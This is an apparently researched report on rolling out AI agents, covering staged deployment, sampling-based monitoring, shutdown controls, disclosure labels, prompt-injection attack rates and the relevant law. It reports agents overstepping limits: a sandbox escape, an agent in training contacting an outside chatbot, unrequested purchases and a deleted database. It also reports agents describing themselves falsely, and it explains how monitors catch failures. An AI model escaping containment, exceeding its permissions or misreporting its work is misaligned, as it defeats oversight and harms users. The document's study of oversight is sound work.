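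A model update during a rollout can also make new tests necessary. The retailer's schedule depends on using the same agent for half a year, but OpenAI wrote in its framework update that it now improves models more often, sometimes without major new training. If the developer allows it, a deployer can keep using one version until the next has passed offline tests and shadow running, then give the new version a small share of the work.

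Replacing an agent with a more capable one may also remove a protection that nobody knew was there. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox. OpenAI reports that its long-running model kept looking for an hour until it found a way out. The earlier models had a clean record partly because they gave up, so that record was poor evidence of how a more persistent model would behave.

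Commercial deadlines put pressure on whoever decides whether to release an agent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people responsible for revenue therefore have the final say before launch. OpenAI has sometimes stopped work despite this pressure. In August 2026 it said it had paused training for two weeks on models it planned to release and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

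In November, OpenAI also began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Outsiders with access to the evidence can make it harder for a company to release a model without careful review, even if they have no vote on the decision.

A company can also change a release requirement when a model is about to fail it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. The argument for this clause is that holding back a model protects few people once a similar one is available. But if every developer has such a clause, a release by the least careful one can allow all the others to relax their requirements, and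 each company judges for itself whether overall risk has risen.

Some changes are legitimate. After its newest models had beaten one test, Anthropic replaced it with a harder one and published how its old safeguards did on the new test. A workable rule is that deployers can tighten a gate at any time, but should loosen one only before they see the results, and should record why and who approved it.

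### Monitoring after general release

At full volume, the retailer can no longer afford to check every refund. If staff check a random share *s* and recognise a share *r* of the failures they see, the average number of failures up to and including the first one they catch is

1 / (s × r)

If checkers review a random 2% of an agent's work and recognise every failure they see, the first failure they catch will be, on average, the agent's 50th. If they recognise only half of the failures they see, it will be the 100th. These averages don't depend on how often the agent fails, though an agent that fails more often will reach its 50th failure sooner.

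After an update, the retailer can catch failures much sooner by concentrating its checks on the new version. It handles about 3,300 refunds a day, so a 2% sample is about 67. If it gives the new version only 5% of the work, or about 167 refunds a day, and uses all 67 checks there, staff will see 40% of the new version's refunds. It would then take an average of 2.5 failures for perfect checkers to catch one. The old version goes unchecked meanwhile, so the retailer should do this for only a few days or hire extra checkers.

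Sampling finds rare, severe failures too slowly, so they need automatic alarms. Software can flag several refunds to the same card, a sudden rise in the average payment or repeated attempts to use a forbidden tool. Some patterns appear only across many accounts. After a public release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for such patterns, including signs of misuse and of models exceeding their authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents in the evidence for later risk assessments. The retailer can similarly add each confirmed failure to its offline tests.

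### Rollback and shutdown

Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or undoing what the agent did. To restore an earlier version, the retailer needs a saved copy of that version's instructions, tools and permissions, and continued access to the same model. If the developer retires the model, the retailer can no longer restore that version. Restoring the agent doesn't reverse wrong payments, so the retailer also needs a record of each action to find the customers affected and correct their accounts.

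Shutting down an agent depends on people as well as software. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

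OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the system that runs the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. The output also stops if the control fails. The control would have shortened the September incident only if the delay came from carrying out the order to stop, not from deciding to give it. OpenAI has also automated that decision in one case, so a training job stops if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

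The retailer's equivalent is to cancel the agent's access at the payment company, so that no money moves even if the agent keeps running. Someone on every shift needs the authority to do this without asking a manager. Staff then have to check the unfinished requests, because a customer may have received money that the order system didn't record, and a restarted agent could pay them again.

The retailer also needs people who can take over from the agent. At three minutes per request, a day's refunds would occupy about 21 clerks. If the retailer has dismissed them all, stopping the agent also stops refunds, so whoever is in charge will hesitate to do it.

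## Telling users what an agent cannot do

During a staged rollout, the deployer learns where an agent fails, but later users know its limits only if somebody tells them. They can currently learn about those limits from labels such as "beta", notices that the agent makes mistakes, and terms of use. A few agents also have a system card, the developer's published report on a product's tests and known risks.

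### Labels, notices and terms

"Beta" and "research preview" both mean that a product is unfinished, but they don't indicate how much damage a mistake could do. Anthropic uses "beta" in its help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* for a feature that lets Claude click and type on the user's own computer. OpenAI uses the same word in its *ChatGPT release notes* for a feature that suggests the user's next message but doesn't send it. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, it described them as a beta for Enterprise customers but did not use the word for people on its Pro plans.

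Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objects to companies calling an agent a research preview while selling it in their premium plans. In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (2025), she argues that this seems to let them profit from an early release while avoiding accountability for failures. Operator, which OpenAI first sold only with its $200-a-month plan, fits her description.

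Notices about mistakes often appear far from the promises they qualify. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) says near the top that "you're always in control" and that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions. Partway through, it says that ChatGPT "is trained to" ask before a purchase. This is a weaker promise, because an agent trained to ask may still fail to, as Operator had shown by placing an egg order the user had not requested. The statement that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" appears under the last heading.

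The same post reported that the agent scored 45.5% on a test of editing spreadsheets, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. The human score, 71.3%, appeared only in a table at the end. OpenAI therefore disclosed a significant limit of its agent but presented it as an achievement.

Some current notices give advice that users can follow. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to check web addresses and confirmation requests, and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that, by default, this browser asks before using a website and requires a separate confirmation for consequential actions.

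Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for its browser agent, warns that the risk "is not zero" and strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites during the 2025 pilot, but has since replaced the block with this warning and a request for permission before Claude opens such a site. The page also contradicts itself, listing "inputting sensitive data" as prohibited in one place and entering sensitive information as needing confirmation in another. A user can't tell whether the agent will refuse to type a passport number or ask first.

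The first help page for the feature that controls the user's computer warns that "This capability comes with risks" and links to a second page, where Anthropic explains that Claude works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". A user who reads only the general warning does not learn what the risk is.

Terms of use usually make the user responsible for what goes wrong. Anthropic writes on its Claude in Chrome page, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and sent messages. Joshi notes that most developers supply their agents "as-is", with no promise about how well they work. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article from the law firm Proskauer, had predicted such terms. It cited the Humane Ai Pin, a wearable assistant whose maker accepted no responsibility for any damage and required users to cover claims arising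 from their use of it. These terms settle who pays for a failure, as far as the law allows, but they don't help users judge how likely one is.

### The AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what developers had published about 30 leading agents by December 31, 2025. They used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria:

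- **Agency:** The agent had to pursue complex goals with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks.
- **Impact:** It needed substantial public interest (such as 10,000 online searches), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several AI safety or transparency initiatives.
- **Practicality:** It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills.

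The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each from public sources. They did not test the agents.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
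| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers publish information only about the underlying model. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes the lead author, Leon Staufer, as saying that these developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". The test by Zhang and colleagues supports this criticism, because GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolding affected how often it exceeded its authority, and a report on the model alone would not cover the scaffolding.

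A developer can also say that a test took place without publishing the results. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into its agent platform, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments, so the index may contain errors that a developer could have fixed. It also can't be used to judge how safe an agent is, because a developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing. It leaves out specialised products, such as an agent that only handles refunds, and it goes out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, one of the four agents with a system card.

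### What a published attack rate leaves out

Some developers publish how often their agents resist prompt injection. Anthropic reported that an early agent blocked 88% of attempts, and Joshi pointed out that more than one in ten succeeded. She also asked which attacks the company had tried, whether other companies' figures were comparable, and whether that failure rate was acceptable in finance or healthcare.

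The way a company counts attacks matters too. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, which allowed 100 attempts in each test environment, 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against its browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. But an attacker needs only one success to steal a file. If every attempt had the same 1.4% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

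1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 76%

The attack attempts were probably not independent, and the published average doesn't show how the successes were distributed. If nearly all of them came in a few environments, the agent resisted almost every attack in the rest. If they were spread evenly, at least one attack succeeded in almost every environment. The average also doesn't show whether a successful attack leaked a password or only opened the wrong page.

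These criticisms apply only to companies that publish something, and Joshi calls the early figures a welcome start. Even an incomplete figure gives a deployer more to question than no figure. To make the figure useful, the developer would need to add the kinds of attack, the number of attempts, the share of environments where any attempt succeeded and the worst result.

### Agent washing

Investors also rely on what companies say about agents. *Agent Washing* (2026), a memo by the law firm Debevoise, uses the term in its title to mean making misleading claims about agents, such as calling ordinary automation an agent or exaggerating how much an agent does without people. Such claims are easy to make because companies use the word "agent" for anything from a chatbot that makes one request to other software to a system that plans and acts across a whole business.

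Specific claims about agents are easier to disprove than general claims about AI. "AI assists with analysis" is too vague to test. But if a company says its agent "reviews contracts", a regulator or journalist can compare the claim with the agent's failure rate and the amount of work people still do.

Leaving out known limits can mislead investors as much as exaggeration can. Suppose the large retailer from the rollout example tells investors that its agent handles 100,000 refunds a month and has cut costs. If clerks still approve every payment, the retailer has exaggerated the agent's autonomy. If the agent does work alone, but the retailer knows that it regularly sends refunds to strangers, investors will underestimate the costs even though both statements may be true. When the retailer later admits the problem, investors can use the admission as evidence that its earlier statements were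 incomplete.

Debevoise warns that such omissions can create liability, but cites no court decision about agents. It applies legal arguments already used against exaggerated claims about AI in general. It advises companies to keep test results and deployment records that support each claim, and to describe only as much autonomy as their controls allow. For example, a company should not market an agent as acting autonomously if the agent needs approval before it contacts outsiders.

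### What a useful disclosure contains

The records that support a claim to investors can also support a disclosure to users. A useful one answers six questions:

1. Which tasks did the company test?
2. How often did the agent fail, and how uncertain is that figure?
3. What was the worst failure?
4. What can the agent do without approval?
5. How can the user undo it?
6. When did the test take place, and on which version?

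Uncertainty in test results matters because an agent with "no failures in testing" may have been tested on only 50 orders, too few to rule out a 5% failure rate.

The table compares two invented disclosures for Larder, a fictional agent that orders groceries. The generic notice resembles those on real products.

| What the user needs to know | Generic notice (invented) | Sample label (invented) |
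|---|---|---|
| Tested tasks | "Larder is in beta." | Orders under $150, in English, from three supermarkets. We have not tested orders for medicine. |
| Failure rate | "Larder can make mistakes." | Larder got the item, quantity, price or address wrong in 34 of 2,000 test orders, or 17 in 1,000. The true rate is probably between 12 and 24 in 1,000. |
| Worst failure | Nothing | Larder ordered a sauce containing peanuts for a customer with a peanut allergy. This happened in one of the 100 test orders that listed an allergy. |
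| Actions without approval | "Please supervise Larder." | Larder places orders up to $60 and replaces items that are out of stock. It cannot spend more until you approve. |
| Means of undoing them | "You are responsible for all orders." | You can cancel free of charge for 30 minutes. After that, shops do not refund fresh food. |
| Date and version | Nothing | We tested Larder 3.1 on October 5–16, 2026. These results do not cover later versions. |

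The generic notice would be equally true if Larder got half its orders wrong or one in a million, so it can't help anyone decide whether to use Larder. From the sample label, a parent of a child with a peanut allergy knows not to use the agent, and everyone else knows to check each order within half an hour.

The full label is too long to read before every order. The order screen could show a shorter warning: "Wrong in about 17 of 1,000 test orders. Do not use if anyone has a food allergy. You have 30 minutes to cancel." The other details could be one tap away.

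The deployer is usually best placed to write the label because it chooses the agent's tasks and permissions. But the deployer relies on the developer for an accurate list of tools and notice of model changes. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the documentation for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, was so sparse that the programmer Simon Willison had to ask the agent to list its 223 tools. Agents can describe themselves incorrectly, as Replit's did, so their descriptions are a weak basis for a label.

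A deployer can add results from outside tests, such as Gray Swan's tracker of how often models cheat. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. These results help a buyer compare models but can't replace a test of the finished agent.

### How disclosures go wrong

Even an accurate disclosure can soon be out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* began with a notice that the product "is no longer available", but further down it still listed the plans on which agent mode was "currently available" and explained how to start it. OpenAI labeled its 2025 launch post more clearly, and a line near the top now marks the whole post as outdated.

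The Claude in Chrome page has a less obvious version of this problem. In late November 2026, Anthropic still gave an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Claude Opus 4.8, although it had released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The figure doesn't cover the newer models, which may be safer. The page also advises users to review Claude's proposed actions before approving them, but the agent's side panel now approves most actions automatically by default.

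Developers change models too often for anyone to keep labels current by hand. OpenAI added four models to ChatGPT Work and Codex from September 22 to October 26, 2026. A deployer can have its software compare the model version on the label with the one in use, and replace the label's test results with "not yet tested" when the versions differ.

Averages can hide severe failures. In Larder's overall failure rate of 1.7%, the peanut sauce counts as one wrong order, the same as the wrong brand of pasta. A customer with an allergy needs to know that one order in 100 was dangerous, and that with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 4.7%. A label should therefore report severe failures separately, as a rate among the people they could harm.

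A disclosure may also reach the buyer but not the people the agent affects. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Platforms for building business agents generally leave this to the business that deploys the agent, which may not know it is expected to tell anyone or may prefer not to.

Some purchasers pass on warnings. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a notice for the university's users, explains prompt injection and mentions documented cases of the agent deleting files that users wanted to keep. A notice like this reaches the people who give the agent its tasks, but not the outsiders who receive its emails or run the websites it visits.

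A label can't help outsiders decide whether to accept the risk, because someone else has already decided for them. A warning on Claude's help page would have done little for the Philadelphia police. They needed a notice in the tip itself that an AI had written it, and a way to contact Anthropic. ChatGPT agent provided part of this by digitally signing its web requests so that websites could confirm where they came from. It was the only one of the 30 agents to do so. The shoe shop could add a line to every message its agent sends, telling customers that an AI made the decision and giving them the phone number of a clerk who can reverse it.

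## What the law already requires

Developers and deployers can still mostly choose what to tell users about an agent's limits, but they already have other legal duties. Few of the relevant laws mention agents. Legislators wrote them for AI systems in general, bank payments or advertising, so a deployer has to work out which ones cover a particular agent. The table groups the main duties by what they require, as of December 5, 2026.

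| Task | Rule | Who must comply | From when | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for most | Only in high-risk uses |
| Supervise and disclose | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Companies that use AI in major decisions about people | January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Only if they influence such a decision |
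| Disclose | EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for most | Only in high-risk uses |
| Disclose | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly developers | August 2, 2026 | Yes for conversations, unclear for actions |
| Disclose | US ban on deceptive claims | Most businesses, but not banks | 1938 | Yes |
| Report incidents | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Yes, through the model |
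| Report incidents | California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | January 1, 2026 | Only for extreme incidents |
| Report incidents | White House demand | All AI companies | October 9, 2026 | Yes, but with no stated penalty |
| Compensate | California's AB 316 | Anyone sued over AI they built, changed or used | January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Compensate | EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers, including software makers | Products sold after December 9, 2026 | Yes, but not for purely financial losses |

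### Supervising the agent

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It does not define AI agents, but its definition of an AI system includes software with "varying levels of autonomy" whose output can influence a physical or virtual environment. Its rules on supervision apply only to high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems whose uses appear on a fixed list, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The second is mostly AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device.

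Because the list names uses, the same agent can be high-risk in one job and not in another. An office assistant that only pays invoices is not on the list, but it becomes high-risk if the office uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, an office that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose its developer did not intend takes on the developer's legal duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

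Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them. Developers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, to follow the developer's instructions and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

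Neither article sets a minimum share of failures that supervisors must catch. A deployer could train its reviewers, give them authority and keep the logs, and those reviewers could still miss most of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did.

The original deadline for the listed uses was August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and moved the deadline to December 2, 2027. It also moved the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Its preamble attributes the delays to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The law narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude software whose only purpose is convenience or automation.

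People in the EU can already demand human involvement in some decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a clerk approves whatever an agent recommends. White & Case note that amendments to the regulation are still under negotiation.

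In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state law on high-risk AI, but on May 14, 2026, the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas, which include jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The law would probably cover an agent that screens tenants, but probably not one that issues refunds for boots.

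Colorado's amended AI law will let people who receive an adverse decision correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy advocacy group, points out that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. In late October, business groups asked the attorney general to reconsider his draft of the detailed rules, partly because they had so little time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

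Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, choose points where a person must approve its actions, and check over time that this approval still works. It also recommends gradual rollout and telling users what an agent can do. The framework is much closer to what a deployer needs than Article 14, but it is voluntary.

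### Telling people about the agent

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of disclosure that the invented grocery agent Larder had. Developers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and the supervision it needs. But a grocery agent is not high-risk, and the instructions go only to the deployer, so the shopper would have no right to see the agent's failure rate. Some bills would require warnings.

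Article 50 covers many more agents and has applied since August 2, 2026. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its developers must design it so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule should change common practice, since most agents in the AI Agent Index were not documented as disclosing that they are AI.

Article 50 also requires developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

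It is unclear whether developers must also mark an agent's actions. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that they probably must mark web requests, including online payments, and actions in a browser. It reasons that Article 50 covers AI outputs and that an action is plausibly an output. Labels would also serve the article's purpose, because people could otherwise mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion. Developers could put the label in the request's metadata, which a website's software can read.

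The article's wording makes this reading harder to defend. It lists audio, image, video and text "content", and a payment request is text only in a technical sense. The argument is stronger for a product review or a "like", which can change what people believe, than for a payment that only a bank's computer reads. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on Article 50, but a court could still interpret the article differently from the guidelines.

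GovAI also argue that labels must be verifiable, so that a website can check who issued one and whether anybody has altered it. ChatGPT agent's signed web requests showed that this is technically possible. A developer that signs its agents' requests now would be prepared for the stricter reading at fairly low cost. But GovAI acknowledge that labels may stop being useful if most online activity comes from AI and everyone ignores them.

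Chinese law has a similar gap. Since September 2025, online services in China have had to put visible labels, hidden labels or both on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, but this rule does not cover actions such as payments. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer services to the public in mainland China to stop unlawful output and report it, but they exempt tools that a company uses only internally.

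No US federal law generally requires companies to disclose an agent's failure rate, but the claims they do make must be truthful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

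In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency cited testing that found 53% accuracy on general text, and ordered the company to stop making such claims without evidence. A company that advertises an agent as always asking before it spends money would also need evidence for that claim. One unwanted purchase, such as the eggs Operator bought, would not prove deception by itself, but internal records of repeated unconfirmed purchases would make the claim much harder to defend.

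### Reporting incidents

In the EU, the incident-reporting duty already in force applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights, to the Commission's AI Office. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

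Article 73 separately requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. When this duty starts is less clear. The 2026 amendments postponed Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce Article 73 before those rules apply.

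California's SB 53 covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Replit's database deletion and Claude's false police tip would not qualify as incidents.

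The White House has demanded far more, with less legal backing. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump created in September 2026, responded on October 9 to Anthropic's report on the visa applications and the police tip. According to Curi and colleagues, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm and work with those affected to prevent a repeat. It called these steps "not optional" but named no penalty.

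The statement refers to the previous month's agreement between the White House and leading developers, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Calling a duty compulsory does not by itself give an agency the power to punish those who ignore it, and a company that did not sign the agreement has even more reason to ask where the duty comes from.

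The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. Adopting it began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, and that period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, was assigned to design a way for companies to report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

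The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends telling the government and affected outsiders about incidents, and says deployers may follow the practices too. Its definition of a "control incident" is the most useful part for anyone writing a reporting policy. An agent must have taken significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that broke limits set by its operator, such as making unauthorized payments. Actions that result from prompt injection do not count, because the guidance treats the attacker's text as an instruction.

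To encourage reports, task force officials urged agencies at a November 12 meeting to relax their enforcement and to cap penalties for at least the next 12 months, according to an unnamed official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attendees also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could describe attacks without fearing legal consequences.

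Leniency makes sense because a company that expects punishment has an incentive not to look for incidents. But if companies face no penalty for staying silent and little penalty for the incident itself, their reports will depend on goodwill. The FTC could provide some pressure. 金融界 reports that the FTC signalled possible legal action over unsafe AI products days after the September agreement. The agency has also long treated broken public promises about privacy as deceptive, and it might treat a broken promise to report incidents the same way.

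### Paying for harm

Most claims over an agent's mistakes will rest on the long-established law of contract or negligence. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that negligence generally requires the injured person to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Agents make each of these elements harder to prove. One company may have trained the model, another written the scaffolding and a third chosen the permissions, and the injured person seldom has the records to show whose decision caused the harm.

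A company may not be able to avoid liability by blaming its AI agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make the defendant automatically liable, who can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

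EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or a company's deleted business records. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's law.

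### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose Elena uses a household finance app whose agent runs on another company's model. She asks the agent to pay her landlord €900. It finds an outdated account number in an email and sends the money to a stranger.

If Elena lives in France, the AI Act gives her little protection. Paying rent is not a high-risk use, so nobody has a duty under Articles 14 or 26 to supervise the agent, even after 2027. The Act requires that she know she is dealing with an AI, which she already does. GovAI reads Article 50 as also requiring a label on the payment request. The label would have shown the bank that software sent the request, but not that the account number was wrong.

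EU payment law is more useful. Since October 2025, it has required banks in the euro area to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, and to warn the customer if it doesn't. If Elena's bank failed to check, it owes her a refund. If it warned her and she went ahead anyway, it generally doesn't owe her a refund, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

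But the agent may have clicked past the warning without telling the customer. The payment rules assume that customers read the warning themselves, and they do not settle whether an agent's click counts as the customer's. The app may also have broken EU law, which bars companies licensed to start payments for customers from changing the payee. A court would have to decide whether using the wrong number for the right landlord counts as changing the payee.

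Elena could also claim against the app's owner under her contract and French law. The Product Liability Directive would not help, because she lost only money. She probably has no contract with the model's developer, so the app's owner may have to seek a share of the cost from the developer, under terms the developer wrote.

If Elena lives in California, the result depends heavily on who runs the agent. Federal rules require a bank to investigate errors that customers report, usually within ten business days, and an incorrect transfer counts as an error. If her bank runs the agent, she has a strong case for a correction. If she gave another company's app access to her account, the bank can argue that she authorized the app to make payments. Under the official commentary on these rules, customers are responsible when someone they gave access to, such as a relative, does more than they allowed.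 Regulators wrote that about people, and whether it applies to software is unsettled.

If Elena sued the app or the developer, AB 316 would prevent them from arguing in their defence that the agent acted by itself. She would still need a legal basis for her claim. California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so she would probably rely on her contract with the app, which may limit how much the app owes her. If the app had advertised that it never pays the wrong person, the FTC could take action over the advertising, but Elena would not necessarily get her money back.

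Nobody would have to report the mistake under SB 53, because it hurt no one physically and revealed no catastrophic risk. The White House demand covers "incidents" without defining them. Under the federal agencies' voluntary definition, much depends on how the money went astray:

- If the agent had permission to pay and used the wrong number, it made an ordinary error and probably did not break a limit.
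- If it got around a rule that required Elena's approval, the payment could be a control incident.
- If a thief planted the number in the email as an instruction, the definition excludes it.

A deployer that wants to learn from its failures should record all of these, since the customer loses the same €900 each time.

### Tying liability to autonomy

Soder and colleagues, writing for the European think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, propose that liability should fall on whoever has control. They take the idea from British law on self-driving cars. Under a 2024 act, a person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for how the car behaves while it is driving itself. That responsibility passes to the company authorized to put the system on the road, typically the manufacturer or software developer. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays victims first and then recovers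 the money from whoever was at fault.

The proposal sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside tools they can reach. The user keeps most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, but most of it passes to the developers at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement. Courts would treat the companies that built the model and the scaffolding as jointly responsible, so that the victim doesn't have to work out which one made the decisive mistake.

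Liability at the middle levels is less settled. Soder and colleagues say in one place that responsibility begins to shift at level 3, and in another that they expect users to remain liable through level 3. Many disputes would arise at that level, because products that work alone and ask for occasional approval are already common.

The main argument for the proposal is that it places the cost of harm on those who can prevent it. Elena could not see which email the agent used, but the app's owner could have limited payments to accounts she had approved. Developers would also have a financial reason to build logs, approval steps and emergency stops.

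The opposite incentive is a serious problem because, if an approval prompt keeps liability with the user, a developer can protect itself by adding prompts, even ones it knows people accept without reading. A court would have to ask whether the user could realistically have caught the mistake. If Elena's prompt showed only "Pay landlord €900?", approving it gave her no control over the account number. The proposal aims to protect users who lack meaningful oversight, but a level assigned to the whole agent cannot show whether a particular prompt gave them that oversight.

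The comparison with cars is also imperfect because a car's records can show whether it was driving itself, while an agent can wait for approval of one payment and make the next alone, and a deployer can change its permissions in a minute. The deployer also has no clear place in a scheme that divides everyone into developers and users. A shop that sets its agent's refund limit has more control over losses from refunds than the customer who asks for one, and often more than the company that trained the model.

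In California, the proposal might also conflict with AB 316. A user sued over a level 5 agent would want to argue that the agent acted without the user's control, which sounds much like the defence the law forbids. AB 316 still allows the user to argue that the developer was at fault, but the user would then have to show what the developer did wrong.

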